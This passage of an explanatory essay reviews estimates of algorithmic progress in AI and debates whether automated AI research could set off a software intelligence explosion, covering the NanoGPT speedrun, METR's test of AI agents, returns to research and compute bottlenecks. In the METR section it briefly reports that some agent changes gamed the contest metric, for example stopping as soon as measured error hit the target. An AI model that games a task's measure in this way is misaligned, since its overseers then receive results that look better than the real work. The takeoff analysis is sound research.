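The study extrapolates very far, from experiments that used at most around 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to models trained with more than ten thousand times as many. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the ones tested. However, the two changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the slopes of the curves is 25% larger or smaller than measured. The study covers no innovations after 2023.

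If the finding is right, the yearly figures partly reflect growth in training scale as well as new algorithms. Suppose a method makes training 10 times more efficient at today's scale and 20 times more efficient at ten times that scale. A developer who already uses the method would double its measured advantage over the old approach by building the larger model, without any new ideas. It could not make this gain with a fixed stock of chips.

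Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each word. For a series of ever-larger models of this kind, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

### How much of it is data

"Algorithmic progress" in these studies means all progress that compute doesn't explain, so it includes improvements in the training data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data accounts for most of it. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now select and clean their text carefully and use other models to write large amounts of it.

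Anson Ho, who led both studies by Ho and colleagues, found this partly convincing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thought that better data and methods that depend on scale could each explain part of the gap, but wasn't sure that together they explained all of it. Training compute grew little in the year before Ho wrote, while capabilities kept improving, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

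Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of data and training recipes separately. They collected a training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At the largest scale they tested, the newest dataset cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is about a third of the product of the separate figures, so multiplying them overstates what a developer gains from having both.

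Patel and Han warned against applying this ratio to the largest models. Small models have little capacity and suffer more from bad text, so careful filtering helps them more. Also, many design improvements were meant to keep training from breaking down in enormous models, so experiments with small models show almost no benefit from them.

The estimates so far compare as follows.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
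|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score against training compute | about 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute needed to repeat a score | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments extended to 2023 scale | about 2.1× | no overall range |
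| Patel and Han, 2026 | Old and new recipes and data at small scale | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Epoch AI's review | Anson Ho's judgement, including later stages of training | about 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The two lowest figures come from experiments that deliberately exclude some sources of improvement. The higher ones come from finished models, which benefit from everything their developers did, including distillation and any special preparation for the benchmarks. Ho's tenfold figure is also meant to include post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text. Developers disclose little about these stages, but early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seem to have brought a gain of around tenfold on some tests.

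Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. At that rate, under the logarithmic accounting introduced earlier, algorithms supplied about 34% of progress if they improved 2.1-fold a year, 44% if threefold and 62% if tenfold. Better algorithms have been a large part of AI progress on any of these estimates, but it isn't clear from them whether algorithms contributed more than compute. A gain that appears only when a better method is combined with more compute also can't be clearly credited to either.

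### Eighty-two steps on one small model

These studies infer progress from models that differ in many ways at once, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, keeps nearly everything fixed. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model, originally GPT-2's smallest version, until its prediction error falls to a set level, and the fastest time wins. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026, over 82 successive records, which is a 33-fold speedup without extra chips.

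The speedup averages about sixfold a year, but much of it came from catching up with techniques that already existed. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, classified the first 77 records, which together produced a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. One of the inventions was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it, so a small contest can produce ideas that work at scale.

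After the early borrowing, progress slowed. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again. From January 2025 to April 2026, contestants cut the time by 57%, a speedup of about twofold a year. Some of this came from keeping the chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the number of calculations. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

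The contest also provides a rare estimate of how much human work each improvement took. In a second study, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record. The total was about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Since January 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, and these figures have hardly risen even as training time more than halved. This is surprising because each step might be expected to get harder once the easy ideas are gone. METR was also surprised and doubted that the pattern would last over a wider range. The hours are also uncertain because they leave out earlier research that contestants drew on and a good deal of general thinking. One contestant put the thinking alone at about 500 hours.

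### Six AI models attempt the same task

METR then gave the contest to six AI models working alone. Each started from the 78th record, set in March 2026 with a time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips to test its ideas on. METR re-ran the results many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variations will find some that look faster by luck.

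The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of expert work would have made training about 4% faster.

METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human experts would make equal progress. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets, because they find easy gains quickly, and worse on large ones. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and Opus 4.8 had the highest. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

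The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because their spending includes chips and the human figure does not. Between 70% and 90% of the agents' spending went on experiments, probably because METR gave them continuous access to so many chips. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much or increased the largest speedup. The two best agents' curves were still rising slowly with spending, but they mostly tried small adjustments to existing settings.

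The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to adopt, though these accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup. He admired GPT-5.5's improvement to how training text reaches the chips, which the model had found by studying its own timing logs. He called the changes overall "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some relied on tricks, such as stopping as soon as the measured error reached the target.

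The test shows that agents of this generation could make real discoveries in a heavily optimised program but could not replace the people who had been improving it. It doesn't measure how much faster those people would work with AI help, which is how companies mostly use AI now. The test is also becoming outdated, since it didn't include Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which the news site The Decoder noted in *METR introduces a new metric* were already out.

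### From human research to automated research

The researchers who made these improvements had more chips every year, which makes it hard to tell how much credit their ideas deserve. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if the price of computing had stayed constant, most of the ideas would never have appeared, because researchers find them by trial and error and each trial uses compute. On that view, even the progress that these studies attribute to algorithms depended heavily on hardware.

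A company with automated researchers might increase its research labour a thousandfold while its supply of chips grew at the usual rate. This has never happened before, so we can't tell from the estimates how the pace of discovery would respond. The tenfold figure might be far too low, because it reflects the work of only a few thousand people, or far too high, if much of the gain came from scaling up a few old inventions.

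The importance of data may help automated researchers. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data seem to have come from simple experiments, in which someone trains models on different selections of text and keeps the best selection. AI could run many such experiments. However, most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a point. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

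The speedrun is some evidence that improvements won't run out soon. Contestants working part-time found a 33-fold speedup in a model that thousands of programmers already knew well. The last improvements took about as much effort as those of a year earlier, though each was a gain of only one or two per cent.

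## When would AI that improves its own software keep accelerating?

Past efficiency gains did little to increase the number of people looking for new ones. In the software loop, each gain lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which look for further gains. These are usually harder to find because the easy ones have already been found. Progress speeds up if the research force grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and otherwise slows down.

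Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate both acceleration and slowdown with a small example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

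Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Each doubling still requires more work than the last, but it takes less time: 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this pattern continued indefinitely, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months.

### The condition for acceleration

In this example, the tipping point comes when each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because twice as many researchers then finish it in the same time. The returns to software research, r, measure this as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far.

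By this definition, doubling efficiency once requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before, and twice as many researchers share it:

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates, while an r below 1 means progress slows. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The calculation can also include gains in the researchers' ability, because Eth and Davidson count such a gain as a doubling if it adds as much output as doubling the number of copies would.

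Suppose the first doubling takes six months, Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace. Each later doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before it if r = 1.2, and about 1.19 times as long if r = 0.8.

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 5th | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 9th | 24.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
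| 13th | 48.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

At r = 1.2, the endless series has a finite sum:

6 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 55 months

In the simple model, efficiency becomes infinite after about four and a half years, but the acceleration is gradual for most of that time. The first six doublings take about 27 months, compared with 36 at a constant pace, and nearly four years pass before a doubling takes only one month. Returns above 1 are therefore not enough for a fast takeoff in the near term.

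They aren't strictly necessary either, because automation could make research much faster at the start. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think leading AI systems now improve by roughly this much in a year from software and hardware together. In this case, the improvement would come from software alone, in systems that could already do all AI research.

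The starting pace depends on how much research the first automated researchers can do. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. However, the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that the doubling time would fall from six months to one or two months.

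### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r from a period when people did all the work by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, across many families of algorithms, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure because the number of programmers is a poor measure of how much work went into improving algorithms.

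They give more weight to image recognition. Epoch AI measured effort there by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also estimated r at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

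Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements these figures leave out. The image recognition estimate covers only the efficiency of training. Developers can also make models run faster and improve them after training, and these gains multiply with better training methods. Including them might as much as double r. Including new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. With these adjustments, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

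All of this research took place while computing power was growing. Researchers could run more experiments every year, which might make r look higher than it would be on a fixed stock of chips. A laboratory that trained models ten times larger could also look for methods that work only at that size, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from methods that help more at larger scale, this effect could be large. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

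That range has 1 in the middle, and the adjustments in both directions rest on judgement, so the historical record makes an accelerating software loop plausible without making it likely. Estimated returns are also higher for hardware than for software. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Eth and Davidson think these numbers may be somewhat too high.

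### How much progress could fit into a year

If r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. The size of a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on r, how fast the explosion starts and how far away the limit is. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combined all three in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. It assumes that computing power then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

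They assume that this change immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. One source for this range was a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so with computing power fixed, software would have to improve 10 times as fast to make overall progress 5 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speedup separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined figure was nearly three times as high.

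They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. They also allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, which makes doubling times shorten or lengthen more slowly.

The limit is the hardest input to estimate. Davidson and Houlden reason that the first automated researchers might need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn, so matching the brain would be a gain of four factors of ten. They add guesses about improvements beyond the brain, such as better training data and learning rules, for a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

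Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20% at least ten years did. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the recent yearly total from software and computing power together, so three years of it requires six years of software progress at the ordinary rate. They thought that fitting thirty years of progress into one would require either an implausible efficiency gain of thirty factors of ten or an entirely new kind of AI.

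One critic objected that guesses determined the result. Davidson and Houlden estimated the room for improvement beyond the human brain at 4 to 10 factors of ten, and the critic found no argument that ruled out a much higher figure. For instance, they estimated that better data might improve learning up to 300-fold, but the critic saw no reason to rule out 3,000-fold or three-million-fold. The critic thought the mathematics and simulations made the forecast look better founded than it was.

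One author replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it approached each input in several ways. He agreed that the estimate of the limit was especially speculative and that its range should be wider, which would leave more room for very dramatic outcomes. But he maintained that the paper contained real evidence about how large the gains could be. Ten orders of magnitude is an enormous gain for most technologies, and r could easily fall below 1 before AI achieved it.

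The objection weakens the 20% figure more than the 60% one. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires about ten factors of ten, so whether it can happen depends largely on the guessed limit. Fitting in three years requires only three factors of ten, which every value in the paper's range allows. The 60% figure depends more on the initial speedup, and the main evidence for that is what a handful of researchers expect. The figure is also conditional on full automation, so it isn't the overall probability of a fast takeoff.

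Other researchers think even the lower end of the range is too high. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt the software loop would produce more than about a tenfold gain in efficiency before it stopped.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

Nobody in this debate expects efficiency to become infinite after 55 months or any other period. But Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the simple equations make this kind of growth look too easy, even before physical limits are considered. They treat improvement as continuous, with each gain helping research immediately, but a better model contributes nothing until it has been designed and trained.

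Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. To see why it matters, suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of current ability. If growth were continuous, ability would reach infinity after exactly one generation. If growth comes in steps, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which takes fifteen months with three-month generations. Ability grows very quickly but stays finite after any finite number of steps.

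The capability curve becomes vertical only if design cycles shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Chalmers's speed explosion meets this condition because each cycle takes half as long as the one before. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. If the cycles do shrink fast enough, each one needs to add only the same fixed amount of capability.

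Researchers who track only doubling times can easily miss whether generation times are changing. If a company always took three months to produce a new model but made a bigger improvement each time, its doubling time would shrink towards zero while its generation time stayed the same.

Eth and Davidson had already considered training time as an obstacle. They pointed out that a developer whose methods became 30 times more efficient could use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Developers could also look for improvements that don't need a long training run, such as better prompts or better software around the model. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

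Ord agrees that generations could become much shorter but doubts that their length could approach zero. An AI agent might redesign the software around itself within seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress in an explosion would accelerate while AI replaced people and shortened each generation, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

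A fast takeoff doesn't require a vertical curve, so none of this rules one out. Ord considers even a constant tenfold speedup dangerous. His argument mainly counts against the more extreme forecasts, in which the last stages take days or hours.

It also limits how much we can learn from an estimate of r. Returns above 1 over the measured range are some evidence that acceleration would continue, but returns beyond it could be quite different. Ord recommends that companies report their generation times as well. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion.

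### More researchers and abler researchers

Another weakness of the simple model is its assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

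Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. AI's capability grows when it can do a larger share of the tasks, and its efficiency grows when the same chips produce more work on the tasks it can already do. The tasks depend on one another, so a lot of progress on one kind of task only partly makes up for slow progress on another.

If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't take over more tasks, the tasks left to humans limit research output. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can replace another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would increase output only about sixfold, and on 90% of tasks about 370-fold.

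If only capability improves, the fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Suppose AI supplies as much labour as the human staff. Even if it became able to do every task, total output could at most double, because the company would have only twice as much labour to divide among the tasks. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. It can happen without full automation, because the share of tasks left to people can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

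Tadepalli calculates one version of r for capability and another for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. From that growth and an assumption about how many tasks of each length there are, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. He estimates efficiency returns of only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

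An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations across these ranges. That figure mostly reflects how little we know, since efficiency returns are almost exactly at the threshold. Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, which holds in 80% of the simulations. The capability estimate assumes that software tasks with known completion times are a fair guide to AI research, but research also includes choosing which problem to work on.

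The result depends most on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Disagreement about past algorithmic progress is therefore also the main reason people disagree about whether the loop will keep accelerating. The model counts the computation that runs AI researchers but not the computation they need to train new models and test ideas, so a shortage of the latter could stop an explosion that the simulations allow.

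### Does today's loop sustain itself?

These estimates mostly concern a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself, with no further growth in human staff or computing power. They follow a gain in efficiency round the loop and multiply three responses:

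return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is another estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the combined benchmark score from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. A 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The missing number therefore has to be at least

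1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

The self-improvement loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises AI research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

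4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes the work of people, which is only one of the things research needs, so total research output would have grown less.

The comparison is less certain than the two percentages make it look. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Anson Ho estimates for the whole development process, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would amount to about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

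Research effort may also have started growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume and the threshold is higher. In a short note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said an extended and rapid acceleration remained possible.

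The trend may matter more than the current 9% figure. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers with their work much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which gave them almost no help. Since the 9% is an average over more than a year, the latest models may already add more per point than the earlier ones did. A loop that doesn't yet sustain itself could start to as AI takes on more of the work.

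### Harder ideas and temporary spurts

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors had required ever more research effort. In terms of the simple model, each doubling took more work than the last, which the model also assumes for the software loop. This doesn't show that the loop must slow down, because the loop itself would supply the extra effort. A company with automated researchers might be able to double their number every few months, which isn't possible with good human scientists.

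A loop that begins to accelerate could still stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways that AI might produce a "growth spurt" by improving only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total computation falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further improvements to the same step could save at most another 0.5 units.

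Some methods are also close to a natural limit. If a program already keeps its chips busy half the time, that figure can at most double. AI may help most with this kind of improvement, because it can quickly check whether a program runs faster. Testing whether a new network design works well in a large model is slower and more expensive. The AI models in the NanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern, since they mostly adjusted existing settings.

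A lasting acceleration might also cover only some abilities, as Chalmers recognised. AI could become far better than people at optimising algorithms, writing code and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can often check the answer, while improving much more slowly at work that has no clear measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software measures would then show a rapid takeoff while much of the economy changed slowly. But a narrow system might discover something that helps more widely, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

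Companies could settle some of these questions with information they already have, including how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers to estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

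## Would limited computing power stop the software loop?

Doubling the number of researchers could help a laboratory much less than doubling its chips. Most ideas for improving AI fail, and researchers usually can't tell whether one works without testing it on a real model. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for each to run one experiment a week. If a million automated researchers replaced them and the number of chips stayed the same, each could run only one experiment about every 19 years.

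The automated researchers could use the wait to design their experiments carefully. People who doubt the software loop think this would help only until every experiment was as informative as possible. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each discovery would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow. Automated researchers also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for experiments. Tadepalli's estimate of a 49% chance of an explosion doesn't account for a shortage of experiments.

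### How well labour can replace experiments

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. A standard formula in economics, the constant-elasticity production function, takes a kind of average of the two inputs:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, and the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour alone cannot raise the pace past a ceiling. At 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the pace is the square root of the product of compute and labour.

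With compute fixed, extra labour speeds up progress as follows.

| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46× | 30× | 2,550× | none |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.41× | 10× | 100× | none |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 6× | 15× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 1.38× | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.33× | 2× | 2× | 2× |

Increasing labour a hundredfold makes progress 30 times faster in the first row and only twice as fast in the last. But doubling labour has nearly the same effect in every row, so we can learn little about an automated laboratory from companies whose staff and equipment change gradually.

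Tom Davidson examines the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment was about 0.7. If AI research worked the same way, an unlimited number of automated researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Across the range of economists' estimates for this elasticity, the maximum speed-up is between about 2 and 100 times.

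Even a sixfold speedup would fade if research effort then stayed at the ceiling. Suppose efficiency now doubles every six months and r is 1, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. After the speedup, the first five doublings would take one, two, four, eight and sixteen months. That is 31 months in total, compared with 30 at today's pace.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

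Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have bought so much more compute per employee that it took up a growing share of their budgets.

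Companies did respond this way, raising compute per employee by about 2.6% when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2.58. With that elasticity in the formula above, a hundredfold rise in labour would make progress about 35 times faster.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and such tests become more expensive as the best models grow. Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments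 would not speed up progress.

The data can't show which version is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute at all four companies, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The first estimate therefore measures how fast training runs grew per employee, and companies had other reasons to enlarge those runs, such as the success of scaling. In the second version, the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the method relies on how companies changed that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

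The first estimate also depends on details, falling to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the last result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, though one above 300. The first version has the better data, but if its equation described research correctly, adding training compute should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

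If the elasticity is above 1, software progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simple model. If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if proportional improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. But if that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### What the middle case does to the returns

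Under Cobb–Douglas, compute imposes no ceiling but lowers the effective returns. Suppose compute has a weight of two-thirds in research and labour one-third. Doubling labour then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so doubling research effort takes three doublings of labour. The effective returns are r divided by three, so acceleration requires an r above 3.

The two-thirds weight on compute comes from company spending. A company that spends its research budget efficiently puts more money into inputs that contribute more, so each input's share of the budget indicates its weight. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute 59% of the total. That share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff, includes their stock compensation, and uses a broader measure of research compute. These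 shares imply dividing the returns by between 2.4 and 4.

OpenAI's recent growth gives an example. In logarithms, its compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency in the field grew by about 1.1, or threefold. This gives

r ≈ 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

and effective returns of about 0.32. Epoch AI's central estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning fall to 0.47 and 0.53. Only its estimate of 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles would stay above 1.

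A threefold cut would put nearly all the central estimates below the threshold, but we shouldn't apply it to all of them. Eth and Davidson already lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, so dividing it by three would count much of the same shortage twice. The cut also assumes that experiments will never need less computing power.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

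Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that experiments would need less computing power during a software explosion. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles too, and the threefold cut disappears.

This argument works only if the same improvements reduce the compute needed for both AI researchers and their experiments. A method that lets finished models run on less compute allows a laboratory to run more AI researchers, but it may do nothing for an experiment that trains a new model. The argument also fails if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. A laboratory whose largest run uses a tenth of its yearly compute can run at most 1,000 experiments a year at 1% of that size, however efficient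 its algorithms become.

Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier training runs. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up for the loss, which weakens this evidence. An automated laboratory would also have more researchers, but whether they could make up for much scarcer experiments is the point in dispute.

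Researchers could instead run very small experiments and extrapolate to larger models. Some improvements carry over. For example, developers of much larger models adopted Muon from the NanoGPT speedrun. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, in which an agent improves the training of a GPT-2-sized model using a single H100 chip. If such results usually transferred to large models, a big company could learn from enormous numbers of these small experiments.

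But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods help more at larger scale, small tests will often miss the best ideas. A researcher could still detect such a method by testing it at several small sizes and watching its advantage grow, but a method that helps only above a certain size would look useless in every small test.

### Better choices and more efficient code

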